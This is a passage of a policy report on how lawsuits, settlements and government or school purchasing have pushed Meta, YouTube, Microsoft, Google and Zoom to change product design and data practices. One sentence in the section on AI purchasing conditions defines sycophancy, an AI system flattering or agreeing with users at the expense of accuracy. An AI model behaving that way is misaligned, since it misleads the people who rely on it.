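The FTC had already obtained design changes by accusing companies of breaking older laws. In 2019 YouTube's owner, Google, agreed to pay $170 million to settle claims by the FTC and New York State that it had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The order required YouTube to let channel owners mark their videos as made for children. YouTube went beyond the order in January 2020, when it began treating everyone who watched a marked video as a child, stopped showing personalised adverts on those videos and switched off their comments. These defaults protect children whose age YouTube doesn't know, although they depend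 heavily on channel owners marking videos correctly.

In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $520 million to settle two FTC complaints. One concerned voice and text chat, which was on by default and put children and teenagers in contact with strangers. According to the FTC, employees had urged the company since 2017 to turn voice chat off by default. The order required Epic to keep both kinds of chat off for under-18s unless a parent or teenager chose otherwise.

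### Why plaintiffs sue over design

Section 230 usually defeats a claim over a harmful video because someone other than the company posted it. But a parent who sues over notifications sent at two in the morning can argue that the notifications would keep a child awake whatever the posts said. New Mexico made this kind of argument against Meta, and the state court rejected the company's Section 230 defence in May 2024, according to *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026). Families suing chatbot makers have also focused on design.

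Once a claim survives this first challenge, the case moves to discovery, when the plaintiff can demand the company's internal documents. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes several of Meta's. A presentation from May 2020 included a graphic with arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". Another, from August 2022, reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours when most people would be losing sleep.

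Other documents concerned contact between adults and minors. In June 2019 Meta's staff found that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers. In an internal chat the following year, an employee attributed 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors to the feature that suggests people a user may know.

*Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* (Lubin, 2026), an account by an expert witness for the state, describes two emails. In a 2017 email, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, remarked that 1.3% of people in the United States spending more than 30 hours a week on the app "sounds like a lot". A researcher replied that it was a judgment call whether the group was big enough to justify a response. In a 2020 email, an employee explained that a "perm block" on the device of someone who had shared child exploitation imagery actually lasted one year.

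The state chose which documents to show, and a chat message is one employee's estimate rather than a study. But the documents made it hard for Meta to argue that it didn't know about the risks, and they identified particular features that a court could change. The judge later issued orders that each addressed a problem described in one of the documents: Meta had to silence notifications at night, stop recommending minors to adults they didn't know, and ban sexual exploiters after one offence.

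A verdict also helps both sides estimate what the pending cases are worth. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who had sued Meta and YouTube over the design of their apps. The verdict is under appeal. Meta, whose 2025 revenue was about $201 billion, takes in that much roughly every 15 minutes. The amount still matters because the case was a bellwether, a trial that courts use to test claims many other plaintiffs are making. Thousands of individuals and school districts have similar suits pending, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). If 3,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the companies would owe $18 billion. Many would win less or nothing, since each has to prove their own harm, but a company can no longer assume the cost will be close to zero.

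Companies can avoid a verdict and the public airing of evidence by settling early. Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reports that YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled with a Kentucky school district before its trial, and Meta followed in May. Such a settlement reveals little about the product and need not change it.

### What the New Mexico judge ordered and refused

The first of two phases in New Mexico's case against Meta was a jury trial over whether the company had misled people about the safety of its platforms. The judge told jurors to count the under-18s in the state who used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The jury found 75,000 violations, equivalent to about 42% of the 180,116 teenagers who, on average, used Instagram in New Mexico each month between 2018 and 2024. At the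 maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, the total was $375 million.

This penalty was for deception, so it enforces a duty to disclose risks. In principle, Meta could avoid another penalty by describing the risks accurately, without changing its products.

The second phase dealt with the products more directly. Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, found that Meta's platforms had created a public nuisance by contributing to a mental health crisis among teenagers and facilitating child sexual exploitation. He compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, which brought the total for both phases to $942 million.

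He also ordered changes to the products in New Mexico. Lubin lists several that limit contact between children and adults. Under-18s' accounts must be private by default, and Meta must not recommend them to adults they aren't connected to or let those adults message them. Every part of the app must have a visible way to report unwanted sexual advances, and a person must review each report within 48 hours. Meta's AI chatbots must not have romantic or sexualised conversations with children. Meta must show adults a warning at least once a month and under-18s at least once a week.

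The judge did not, however, order changes to autoplay and infinite scroll, which keep people watching, in part because of Section 230. That law had not stopped the state from suing over design, but it limited what the state could obtain by winning. A plaintiff can therefore use evidence about infinite scroll to show that a product is harmful and still not get a court order to remove the feature.

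Children's privacy law also limited what the judge could order. He told Meta to improve its age checks and ask for proof of age from users it believed to be under 13, but held that COPPA prevented him from making Meta collect personal data from children, or track them, to check their age. Lubin notes that the FTC had issued a policy statement on this subject earlier in the year, and sees the ruling as a reason for legislators to clarify the law.

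Meta has said it will appeal. The order set no deadline for the changes and covers only users in New Mexico, whom Meta would probably have to identify by their IP addresses. For now, the judgment is better evidence that a court is willing to order design changes than that Meta has made them.

### The August settlement, term by term

On 18 August 2026, twelve days after the New Mexico judgment, claims by four other states went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California. Meta settled eight days later, denying the allegations.

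News reports give different totals for the settlement because there were two agreements. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports $17 billion, while EPIC reports $18 billion. The main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Including Texas also raises the number of attorneys general from 51 to 52.

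The next table compares the main agreement with the New Mexico order. The settlement's terms come from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

| For users under 18 | New Mexico order | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram combined | At most 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit |
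| Access at night | No block | Blocked from midnight to 6am, unless a parent lifts the block |
| Notifications | Mostly off at night and in school hours | Mostly off from 10pm to 7am, and from 8am to 3pm in the school year |
| Like counts | Hidden, unless a parent overrides this | Hidden |
| Private accounts | Required by default | Meta keeps its existing default |
| Autoplay | Judge refused to order a change | Teenagers can turn it off, and parents can require this |
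| Personalised feed | Judge refused to order a change | Teenagers can choose a feed without it, and parents can require this |
| Infinite scroll | Judge refused to order a change | No restriction |

The time limit and the night block are the most important new terms. Both are protective defaults that a teenager can't remove without a parent's permission. The settlement's limit of two hours a day, or about 60 hours a month, is a third lower than the one the New Mexico judge ordered, but parents can lift the settlement's limit. It applies across several accounts if Meta detects that they belong to the same person.

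The limit will affect the heaviest users most. According to Lubin, the most active 1% of New Mexico's teenagers spent more than 30 hours a week on the two apps between 2020 and 2024. A limit of two hours a day would cut that to 14. A teenager who spends an hour a day on Instagram would notice little change during the day. Lubin thinks the worst harms are concentrated among a minority of users. If he is right, the limit affects the right people while changing little for most teenagers. Direct messages are exempt from both the time limit and the night block, so a teenager can still message friends on Instagram at three in the morning.

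The terms on autoplay and personalised feeds are weaker because they only give users controls. Meta must remind teenagers from time to time that they can choose a non-personalised feed, but the personalised feed remains the default. The settlement does not require Meta to change what its recommender system optimises for. In the New Mexico trial, Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, had testified that Meta could include safety and wellbeing goals in its ranking, or ask users more often what they valued.

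Infinite scroll is among the features that the settlement does not address, according to Jennifer King, a Stanford researcher quoted by Bansal and Hendrix. Turning off autoplay does not remove it. Meta says a teenager then has to tap or swipe to see more, but the feed still has no end. The closest substitute for a limit on scrolling is a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, with further prompts when the day's total reaches 60 and 90 minutes.

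The California Attorney General and Meta also describe the rule on like counts differently. The Attorney General calls it a ban on showing them to under-18s, whereas Meta says in its summary that teenagers won't see them "by default". Meta's wording might allow teenagers to switch them back on.

Some of the terms preserve what Meta already did. It will keep teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default and maintain its current limits on what they see. It already blocked filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and has now agreed to block extreme makeup filters too. These terms prevent Meta from quietly reversing the protections, though they don't show that the lawsuit changed the product. Most of the settlement's terms last for ten years. Instagram was under no such order when it removed contact details from its page code and then put email addresses back in.

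Meta must also respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Within a year, it must distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a specified level of accuracy. The protections depend heavily on how accurately it does this, because a 15-year-old whom Meta believes to be an adult gets no time limit.

### The auditor

Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices will choose an independent auditor. Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor can examine the company's staff, systems, raw data and internal communications, and can take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. The auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

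This arrangement could be much stronger than the symbolic audits that Waldman criticised, because the committee helps to choose the auditor and the auditor can see the data behind the company's claims. Its main weakness is that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, objects that parents won't be able to judge for themselves how safe the platform is. The attorneys general can still act on the reports, but researchers will struggle to learn whether the time limit reduced harm, and legislators elsewhere may have to copy it without that evidence.

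Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified against the company, wants "effectiveness obligations" backed by independent measurements of what young people experience. Meta would then have to reduce harm as well as install a feature. Such a duty would be harder to satisfy with a tool nobody uses, but also harder to enforce, because Meta could blame other apps, schools or families for any target it missed.

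### Payments that depend on rivals

The settlement is also meant to solve the competition problem that troubled the New Mexico judge. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Meta has an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible. A 2024 Pew survey cited by the First Judicial District Court found that 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day, 57% used TikTok, and 50% used Instagram.

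About 30% of the money therefore depends on Meta's competitors. Meta will pay half of that share if YouTube adopts a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks and pays an amount equal to the full 30%, and the other half if TikTok does the same. Bansal and Hendrix report that the agreement also names Snap, and that a rival can meet the product condition through a settlement, a law that imposes equivalent duties or verified voluntary compliance. If the rivals accept, Meta's own daily limit falls from two hours to one, and its night block expands to run from 10pm to 7am.

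The states have a financial reason to pursue the other companies. If they succeed, they would receive payments from those rivals and billions more from Meta. Meta would pay more but would no longer be the only large platform with strict limits. Under the agreement, if a rival settles comparable claims with a state on better terms, Meta also gets those terms. A new app could also undo the industry-wide condition if it attracted at least 5 million teenagers who spent at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row.

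This is a more practical answer to the competition problem than refusing to change a shared feature, but it means the stricter protections for Meta's teenage users now depend on decisions by YouTube and TikTok. Meta presumably thinks a one-hour limit is feasible, yet it doesn't have to provide one until its competitors do.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved Meta's settlement with the states on the day the parties announced it. MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reports that her final judgment covered 27 states. The other states presumably need judgments from other courts, since PPC Land reports that each state receives its guaranteed payments only after a court has entered that state's consent judgment. The first instalment was due by 26 September 2026.

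Clay Calvert, a scholar at the think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI), told Bansal and Hendrix that the agreement gave YouTube and TikTok a way to avoid future state lawsuits, but that the companies might object to the product changes or to the price of about $5.3 billion. In November, AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) still described $18 billion as the amount Meta would "potentially pay", which suggests that the rivals had not yet met the conditions.

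The new protections apply automatically only in the states and territories that took part in the agreement, which makes the lawsuits' influence on Meta unusually clear. Florida joined neither the main agreement nor the one with Texas, so it is a useful test. If Meta doesn't give Florida's teenagers the time limit, the settlement is almost certainly why teenagers elsewhere have it.

### Is the price high enough to deter?

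Bansal and Hendrix put the guaranteed part of the main agreement at $12 billion over ten years, or $1.2 billion a year. Meta's 2025 revenue was about $201 billion, so the average annual payment is about 0.6% of that. If the rivals meet the conditions and Meta owes the full $17.1 billion, the share rises to about 0.9%. Both percentages will shrink if Meta's revenue grows.

Tax deductions may reduce Meta's cost further. PPC Land reports that the states must classify at least half of what Meta pays as restitution and remediation. American companies can generally deduct such payments, but not fines. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, deducting half of the total would lower the cost by about a tenth.

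The cost looks larger in the company's accounts. Meta expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion in a single quarter, equal to 5% of its 2025 revenue, and hadn't included this in its previous forecast. Investors and managers would notice that amount. By contrast, Meta's share price fell by only half a percent after the $567 million New Mexico order (Ortutay and Yu, 2026), which is a normal daily movement.

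The New Mexico case gives a rough sense of what Meta could have owed if it had not settled with other states. New Mexico has about 2.1 million people, so the $942 million from both phases works out at roughly $440 per resident. The states and territories in the main settlement have around 288 million people, and its guaranteed payments come to about $42 per resident. If all those states and territories had won as much per resident as New Mexico, Meta would have owed more than $120 billion. That outcome was never likely, because juries differ and the New Mexico judgment may not survive the appeal. But even a one-in-ten chance of it would have an expected cost of over $12 billion, about what Meta guaranteed to pay. On these numbers, settling was a reasonable way to avoid that risk, even if Meta had not changed its mind about its products.

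How well a penalty deters depends on how it compares with what a company earns from the design. Six platforms together earned nearly $11 billion from advertising to American under-18s in 2022, according to the Harvard-led estimate cited earlier. Meta's guaranteed $1.2 billion a year is a noticeable share of that market, but a company could treat it as a cost of doing business if it were allowed to keep the design. The settlement requires Meta to change the design, and the two-hour limit reduces the number of adverts that the heaviest teenage users see. These product terms may deter other companies more than the money does, since budgeting for a fine is easier than replacing the advertising revenue lost when teenagers spend less time scrolling.

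### How hidden like counts became compulsory

Litigation can add to a change that a company has already considered, as the history of like counts shows. In 2019 Instagram began a trial in Canada that hid the number of likes on other people's posts. It extended the trial to six more countries that July and to the rest of the world in November. No court or regulator had required this. The company said it wanted people to worry less about how many likes they were getting.

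In May 2021 Instagram and Facebook let all users hide like counts but left them visible by default. Internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published later that year suggest that reputation influenced the decision. Staff had told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the trial of hiding the counts had not changed overall measures of wellbeing, but executives argued that offering the option would make the company look as if it cared about its users.

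By 2021, Meta had built and tested the feature and released it as a user tool. Five years later, the New Mexico order and the multistate settlement changed the default setting for under-18s. This was probably one of the easier terms for Meta to accept, because it required little new engineering and doesn't limit how long anyone stays on the app.

If hiding like counts made no measurable difference to wellbeing in the trial, the order requiring it may not help much either. The average across all users could, however, conceal a benefit to the teenagers who worry most about likes. A teenager whose own counts are hidden may still feel judged if adults can see them. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist quoted by Huamani and Schuettler, particularly welcomed the New Mexico rule. But the courts and attorneys general seem to have chosen this feature partly because it was a familiar and feasible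 target, which doesn't mean that regulating it will be effective.

### Parents, speech and disputed evidence

Meetali Jain, the director of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, thinks the settlement puts too much emphasis on parental controls and too little on the default algorithms. She is right about autoplay and the personalised feed, which stay on unless a family acts. Her criticism is less persuasive for the time limit and night block, which apply until a parent removes them. Teenagers will ask their parents to lift the limit, but it will at least already be on when they ask. A mother in Albuquerque told Huamani and Schuettler that her 13-year-old constantly asked for access to social media and thought she was too strict.

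The free speech objection is harder to answer. Meta can agree to restrict its own product, which avoids the First Amendment ruling the New Mexico judge feared, but the teenagers who can't post between midnight and 6am didn't sign the agreement. The exemption for direct messages only reduces the restriction. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, argues that by asking a court to approve the terms, Meta admits that law enforcers can regulate platform design. That goes too far, because a company may accept terms it believes a court could not have imposed. If a state tried to force the same terms on TikTok, it would still have to win the constitutional argument.

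The evidence that social media harms teenagers is also contested. In the New Mexico trial, the state's expert Zachary Ward estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern they wouldn't have had without social media, and he attributed 21% of all cases to it. Together, the figures imply that nearly half of the state's children that age have a mental health concern, so the term must include more than severe illness.

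Ward based his estimate on a 2023 survey of students and a review of medical research. The First Judicial District Court notes that he adjusted for other factors recorded in the survey, but a survey taken at one time can't easily show whether heavy social media use makes teenagers unhappy or unhappiness leads them to use it more. In reply, another of the state's experts, the psychologist Jean Twenge, testified that most studies following adolescents over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people who cut down on it in experiments become less lonely and depressed.

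Even if social media as a whole causes harm, Meta's share of the responsibility is difficult to determine. Ward's estimate was for social media generally. The judge accepted that Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and other companies shared the blame, and that criminals used Snapchat more than any other platform for sextortion, in which they threaten to publish a victim's intimate images. He also acknowledged that genes, family, poverty and violence affect young people's mental health. He concluded only that Meta was a significant contributor and had to reduce the nuisance to the extent of its contribution.

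Linking the harm to particular features is harder still. Sonia Livingstone, who leads the research centre that published Wood's studies, told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence for each feature will be weaker when researchers test them one at a time, because the features affect children in combination. This supports suing over the product as a whole, but it makes the list of remedies partly guesswork, because a court might order changes to several features and miss the one that makes the others harmful.

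### The cost of waiting

Lawsuits are also slow. According to testimony in New Mexico, an internal report in 2018 described features such as autoplay and endless scroll as "addictive-like". The state sued Meta in December 2023. Meta moved the case to federal court for a time and, after it returned to state court, argued unsuccessfully that the court had no jurisdiction. The jury reached its verdict in March 2026 and the judge ordered changes that August, by which time a child who was 13 in 2018 would have been about 21.

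The threat of a judgment may change a product sooner than the judgment itself. Meta launched Teen Accounts in 2024, while the state lawsuits were pending, although it was also facing pressure from regulators, legislators and parents. A company that expects to lose has a reason to make modest changes before trial that it can show the jury. When Meta settled with the Kentucky school district, it cited its "longstanding work" on protections like Teen Accounts, Reuters reported.

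Discovery can also discourage research inside companies. Plaintiffs used Meta's studies of late-night use and problematic behaviour to show what the company knew, and executives elsewhere may conclude that it is safer not to commission such studies. The settlement partly guards against this by requiring Meta to evaluate regularly how often teenagers encounter potentially harmful experiences, and by giving the auditor access to its data. Companies that have not settled have no such obligation.

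## What government and school purchasing has obtained

A large customer can demand changes to a product before it signs a contract, whereas a lawsuit usually starts after the product has done harm. The customer can also make access to the product's inner workings a condition of the sale, while a plaintiff needs a court's help to see the company's documents.

To impose a design duty through purchasing, a buyer needs a specification of what the product must do and evidence that it does. If the product falls short, the buyer negotiates changes and deadlines. The supplier has little reason to agree unless it believes the buyer might otherwise stop using the product or choose a competitor's.

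A vague specification gives the buyer little to negotiate with. Denmark's data protection regulator, Datatilsynet, told municipalities in its 2024 decision on school laptops, *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education*, that a single clause requiring a product to comply with the law was not enough. Their contracts could instead list the protective measures that their own risk assessments had found necessary.

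European public bodies have a legal reason to do this work, because regulators hold them responsible for the products they choose. When the Belgian finance ministry blamed Microsoft for a compulsory login, the regulator still held the ministry responsible. Nas (2024), a consultant who worked on the Dutch assessments described below, calls the impact assessment an enforcement tool. The Irish regulator handles formal enforcement against the big technology companies, but customers can do their own investigations of a product, and a supplier that processes data on a customer's behalf has to cooperate.

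### Microsoft Office

The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security hired Nas's firm, Privacy Company, to examine the version of Office that government bodies installed on their computers. The ministry negotiated with Microsoft for about 300,000 workstations. The ministry published the results in November 2018, and Privacy Company's *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* called them "alarming".

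Microsoft was using Office to collect records of what individual employees did in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, without telling them. Pressing the backspace key several times in a row could trigger a record. If an employee looked up a word in the online spelling checker, Microsoft could also collect the sentences before and after it. Office recorded 23,000 to 25,000 types of event, compared with at most 1,200 in Windows 10, and Microsoft's engineers could add new types at any time. Customers couldn't switch off the collection, and they couldn't inspect the data because Microsoft encoded it.

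Privacy Company identified eight high risks. Microsoft had agreed to an improvement plan before the ministry published them, and SLM Rijk, the ministry's vendor-management office, immediately offered administrators new settings that reduced the flow of data. Privacy Company also advised government bodies to avoid Microsoft's cloud storage and consider trying open-source software. This advice put some commercial pressure on Microsoft, because most of these bodies still kept their documents in their own data centres and the government was only testing Microsoft's cloud. But Privacy Company conceded that its recommendations would not always be realistic.

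In April 2019 Microsoft released a version of Office that let administrators choose how much diagnostic data it sent. Administrators could also disable 14 online services for which Microsoft decided how to use the data. In a new contract, Microsoft agreed to use the Dutch government's data for three purposes instead of eight, ruled out using it for advertising or profiling, and accepted audits. According to Microsoft (2019), ministers told the Dutch parliament on 1 July that the conditions for using the software had been met, less than eight months after the ministry published the assessment.

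The new settings were not on by default, so an administrator had to choose them. But one administrator can protect thousands of employees who never open a settings page, so these settings can work almost as well as defaults.

Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019) found that the improvements had not reached every version. At least three of the iPhone and iPad apps still sent usage data to an American marketing company that specialised in predictive profiling. Administrators could not disable the services in Office Online that they could disable in the installed version, which Rijksoverheid's *Memo* (2019) called contrary to Microsoft's agreements. The government advised its organisations not to use the mobile apps or Office Online. Privacy Company's later *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps* recorded further promises from Microsoft to reduce six high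 risks in these versions.

This unevenness helps identify what led Microsoft to make the fixes. The GDPR applied to all the versions, so the law alone doesn't explain why Microsoft first fixed the one that the Dutch government had examined and negotiated over.

The product changes reached enterprise customers worldwide, but the contract terms initially covered only Dutch central government bodies. Microsoft's *Introducing more privacy transparency for our commercial cloud customers* (2019), published that November, announced that the company would offer all its commercial customers terms based on the Dutch ones. In August, more than a hundred representatives of European public institutions had met to discuss common terms for cloud suppliers, according to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *The Hague Forum for Cloud Contracting* (2019). In October, the European Data Protection Supervisor,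 which oversees the EU's own institutions, had asked Microsoft to offer them similar changes, Computer Weekly reported. Microsoft may have extended the Dutch terms so quickly because it expected to repeat the same negotiation with many other buyers.

Microsoft openly credited the Dutch ministry, though praising a demanding customer is also good marketing. By contrast, the companies in Wood's study hardly ever credited a law.

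### Google Workspace and Zoom

The Dutch government wanted to be able to use Google Workspace as an alternative to Microsoft's office software. Because it had not yet adopted Workspace, it could threaten not to, which is easier than abandoning software that staff already use. Schools had less freedom because 52% of Dutch primary schools and 36% of secondary schools already used Workspace.

Privacy Company examined Workspace between December 2019 and June 2020 and found ten high risks. Google claimed the right to use diagnostic data, meaning records of how each person used the software, for its own purposes. It later listed 17 such purposes and could change the list at will. A first round of negotiations removed only two of the ten risks. In February 2021 SLM Rijk consulted the Dutch data protection regulator, a step the GDPR requires when an organisation can't reduce a high risk by itself.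 Privacy Company's *Dutch Government Consults Data Protection Authority on Privacy Risks of Google Workspace* (2021) quotes Google's response that it was "willing to assess the feasibility" of changing its role.

On 31 May the regulator advised the education ministers that schools should stop using Workspace before the new school year unless Google solved the problems. Ten weeks later, Privacy Company's *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021) announced an agreement. The timing suggests the buyers needed the regulator's deadline to make their threat credible, though the talks might have succeeded without it.

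Google agreed to handle diagnostic data on its customers' behalf for three purposes instead of 17, to turn off personalised advertising by default for new users, and to build a tool that let administrators inspect the data. Nas and Terra (2024) checked the government version in *Updated verification report Google Workspace Enterprise* and concluded that Google had removed the high risks or reduced them to low ones. However, the inspection tool showed only the last 24 hours, and the contract allowed Google to use diagnostic data in its own right for seven further purposes, including revenue planning and product strategy. *New findings verification review Google Workspace Enterprise* describes five new ways in which Google was processing data that could have created high risks, and that a check of only the promised changes would have missed.

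Zoom made broader concessions. Privacy Company found nine high risks in May 2021, and SURF, which buys technology for Dutch universities, took over the negotiations. By March 2022 Zoom had agreed to process all personal data on its customers' behalf, keep much of it for less time and move the processing to Europe. It also agreed to let administrators decide on new uses of personal data instead of asking individual users to consent. According to Privacy Company's *New DPIA for SURF and Dutch government on Zoom* (2022), the protections also covered guests who joined a university's meeting from a consumer account.

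The three negotiations compare as follows:

| | Microsoft Office | Google Workspace | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risks found | 8 (November 2018) | 10 (June 2020) | 9 (May 2021) |
| Agreement | May 2019 | Summer 2021 | By March 2022 |
| Assessors confirmed the main changes | June 2019, installed version only | June 2023, except data transfers | April 2024 |
| Customers outside the Netherlands | Commercial customers worldwide | New terms promised worldwide in 2023 | Enterprise and education customers in Europe |

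In August 2023, Google also released versions of the Chrome browser and ChromeOS, the operating system on its Chromebook laptops, in which it mainly acts on the school's instructions (Privacy Company, *Special version of Chromebooks for Dutch education sector*, 2024). In *Google Workspace earns Dutch government's stamp of approval* (2023), Schoonis and Venables promised to extend this arrangement to other markets. It is now available in certain countries, but according to Google, schools must accept new terms to get it. Schools that don't accept them remain under Google's general privacy policy.

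The assessments have two weaknesses as evidence. Privacy Company both found the risks and judged whether the suppliers had fixed them, and its clients wanted to continue using the software. Its conclusion of "no known high risks" also depends on each school or ministry following a long list of instructions, which a small school may not have the staff to do. Still, the assessors tested the products and published detailed findings, which is much more than most companies' announcements offer.

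### Chromebooks in Helsingør

In December 2019, when the Dutch assessment of Google began, a father in the Danish municipality of Helsingør complained to the data protection regulator. His child had got a YouTube account through school without his knowledge, and YouTube could display pupils' names, schools and classes. Corrales Compagnucci (2024) writes in *Danish DPA Banned the Use of Google Chromebooks and Google Workspace* that the municipality considered the risk low and argued that it did not have to carry out an impact assessment.

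In September 2021, Denmark's data protection regulator ordered the municipality of Helsingør to carry out a risk assessment of its schools' use of Google Chromebooks and Workspace. On 14 July 2022 the regulator banned both products in those schools and gave the municipality until 3 August to stop using them. It upheld the ban in August but suspended it in September, and by late October it had issued similar orders to 52 other municipalities.

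In January 2024 the regulator held that the municipalities could pass pupils' data to Google so that it could provide the software and keep it secure. But they had no legal basis for letting Google use the data to improve its products, measure the performance of ChromeOS and Chrome or develop new features for them. The regulator also rejected a supplier's market position as an excuse. The municipalities had until 1 August to stop the data flows, get Google to give up these uses or obtain a law permitting them.

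According to DK Nyt (2024), the regulator accepted that summer that the municipalities had met the order, because Google had agreed to stop using pupils' data for these purposes. DK Nyt also reported that the municipalities' association had been asking the government for a legal basis for those uses while it negotiated with Google. If the association had obtained one, the schools would have complied with the law without any change to the product.

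Counting from the same month, Dutch schools took 20 months to reach an agreement with Google, and Danish schools took about four and a half years. Schools in both countries had adopted the software before anyone assessed it properly, so early adoption can't fully explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the Dutch buyers investigated the product together and negotiated through specialists from the start, while the Danish municipality of Helsingør began by defending its purchase.

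The Danish case also shows how slowly one customer's gains can spread, even between countries applying the same EU law. The terms the Danish regulator reviewed in January 2024 still let Google decide how to use diagnostic data from Workspace, more than two years after it had given up most of that freedom in the Netherlands.

The regulators directed their sanctions at the buyers. An Icelandic municipality was fined €19,907 for using Workspace in schools, according to EDPB's *Icelandic SA*. In January 2026 the Danish regulator seriously criticised 51 municipalities, partly over companies outside the EU that process data for Google. *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark* (Goldschmieding, 2026) reports the regulator's view that the municipalities could have avoided the whole affair by making the necessary assessments before buying the product.

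### Accessibility, the oldest test

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which Congress strengthened in 1998, requires American federal agencies to buy and use technology that people with disabilities can use. For example, a website needs text descriptions of its images so that a blind person's screen reader can read them aloud. Since 2018 the federal standard has incorporated the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which are international technical rules. European public buyers have a similar standard, EN 301 549, first published in 2014. Engineers can build to these specifications much more easily than to Article 25.

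The evidence that products meet the requirements is weaker. Suppliers usually assess their own products, using a template published by the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. For each requirement, the supplier states whether the product meets it fully, partly or not at all. A buyer without its own testers has to trust the answers. The threat to buy elsewhere is also limited, because if no product meets every requirement, an agency may buy the one that comes closest. This rewards the most accessible product only if the suppliers' reports are accurate.

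The results have been poor. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, found in its assessment for 2023 that less than 30% of agencies' most-viewed technology and content fully conformed, although the first detailed standards had taken effect in 2001. But the figure includes material that agencies produced themselves, so it doesn't measure how many purchased products failed.

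Every year WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, runs automated tests on the home pages of a million popular websites, most of which no government bought. It detected accessibility failures on 97.8% of them in 2019 and 94.8% in 2025. In this rough comparison, federal technology seems to do better, especially since full conformance is harder to achieve than a page without errors that software can detect. However, the agencies reported their own results, the samples contain different things, and Section 508 also covers technology that agencies build themselves, so the gap is weak evidence that purchasing rules made products more accessible.

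The Dutch negotiators had a less precise legal standard than Section 508 but collected better evidence. They paid outsiders to record what data the software sent and to check again after the supplier claimed to have fixed it.

### Conditions on AI

Public buyers have begun to set conditions when they buy AI systems, though few of these concern how the systems affect the people who use them. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public government data without consent. It also wanted terms that make it easier to change suppliers. In July an executive order limited agencies to language models that follow the principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and in December the Office issued guidance on applying them.

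Neither principle mentions users' wellbeing. Truth-seeking comes closest to protecting it, because it seems to rule out some sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. But a chatbot that answers every question accurately could still encourage a lonely person to talk to it all night.

School contracts have mostly dealt with data. The National Data Privacy Agreement, a standard contract that many American school districts use, prohibits suppliers from using pupils' data for targeted advertising. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA for SURF on Zoom* (2024) records that Zoom left its built-in assistant, AI Companion, off by default for education customers in the EU. This default is protective, but Zoom adopted it as a privacy measure.

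England's Department for Education went further in January 2026, when it expanded its safety standards for generative AI products in schools to cover pupils' mental health, emotional and cognitive development, and manipulation. The new standards come much closer to a duty to serve users' wellbeing. But they are only guidance, so their effect on products will depend on whether schools insist on them and can test suppliers' claims. Experience with accessibility purchasing suggests that a supplier's own declaration won't be enough.

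### When the buyer doesn't represent the user

Purchasing protects users only as far as the buyer shares users' interests. The Dutch government had good reasons to keep its employees' data from reaching Microsoft, but less reason to limit what the government itself could learn about them. Privacy Company warned that employers could use the logs in Google Workspace and Zoom to monitor staff, but rated the risk low and left employers to restrict their own use of the logs.

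The negotiators also had little influence over the consumer services attached to the products they were buying. Under the 2021 agreement, Google could still use data from YouTube, Maps and Photos for 33 broad purposes, including behavioural advertising. Schools could block these services or embed selected YouTube videos in lessons. A pupil who wanted to use YouTube itself still needed a private account on Google's ordinary terms, even though a YouTube account had started the dispute in Denmark.

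Most social media apps and companion chatbots, which sustain a human-like relationship with their users, have no institutional buyer. A teenager pays nothing to use Instagram. An adult who subscribes to a companion chatbot pays for it, but can't negotiate the terms or commission anything like the 91-page report in which Nas and Terra checked Google's promises. Parents can refuse an app, but they do so individually.

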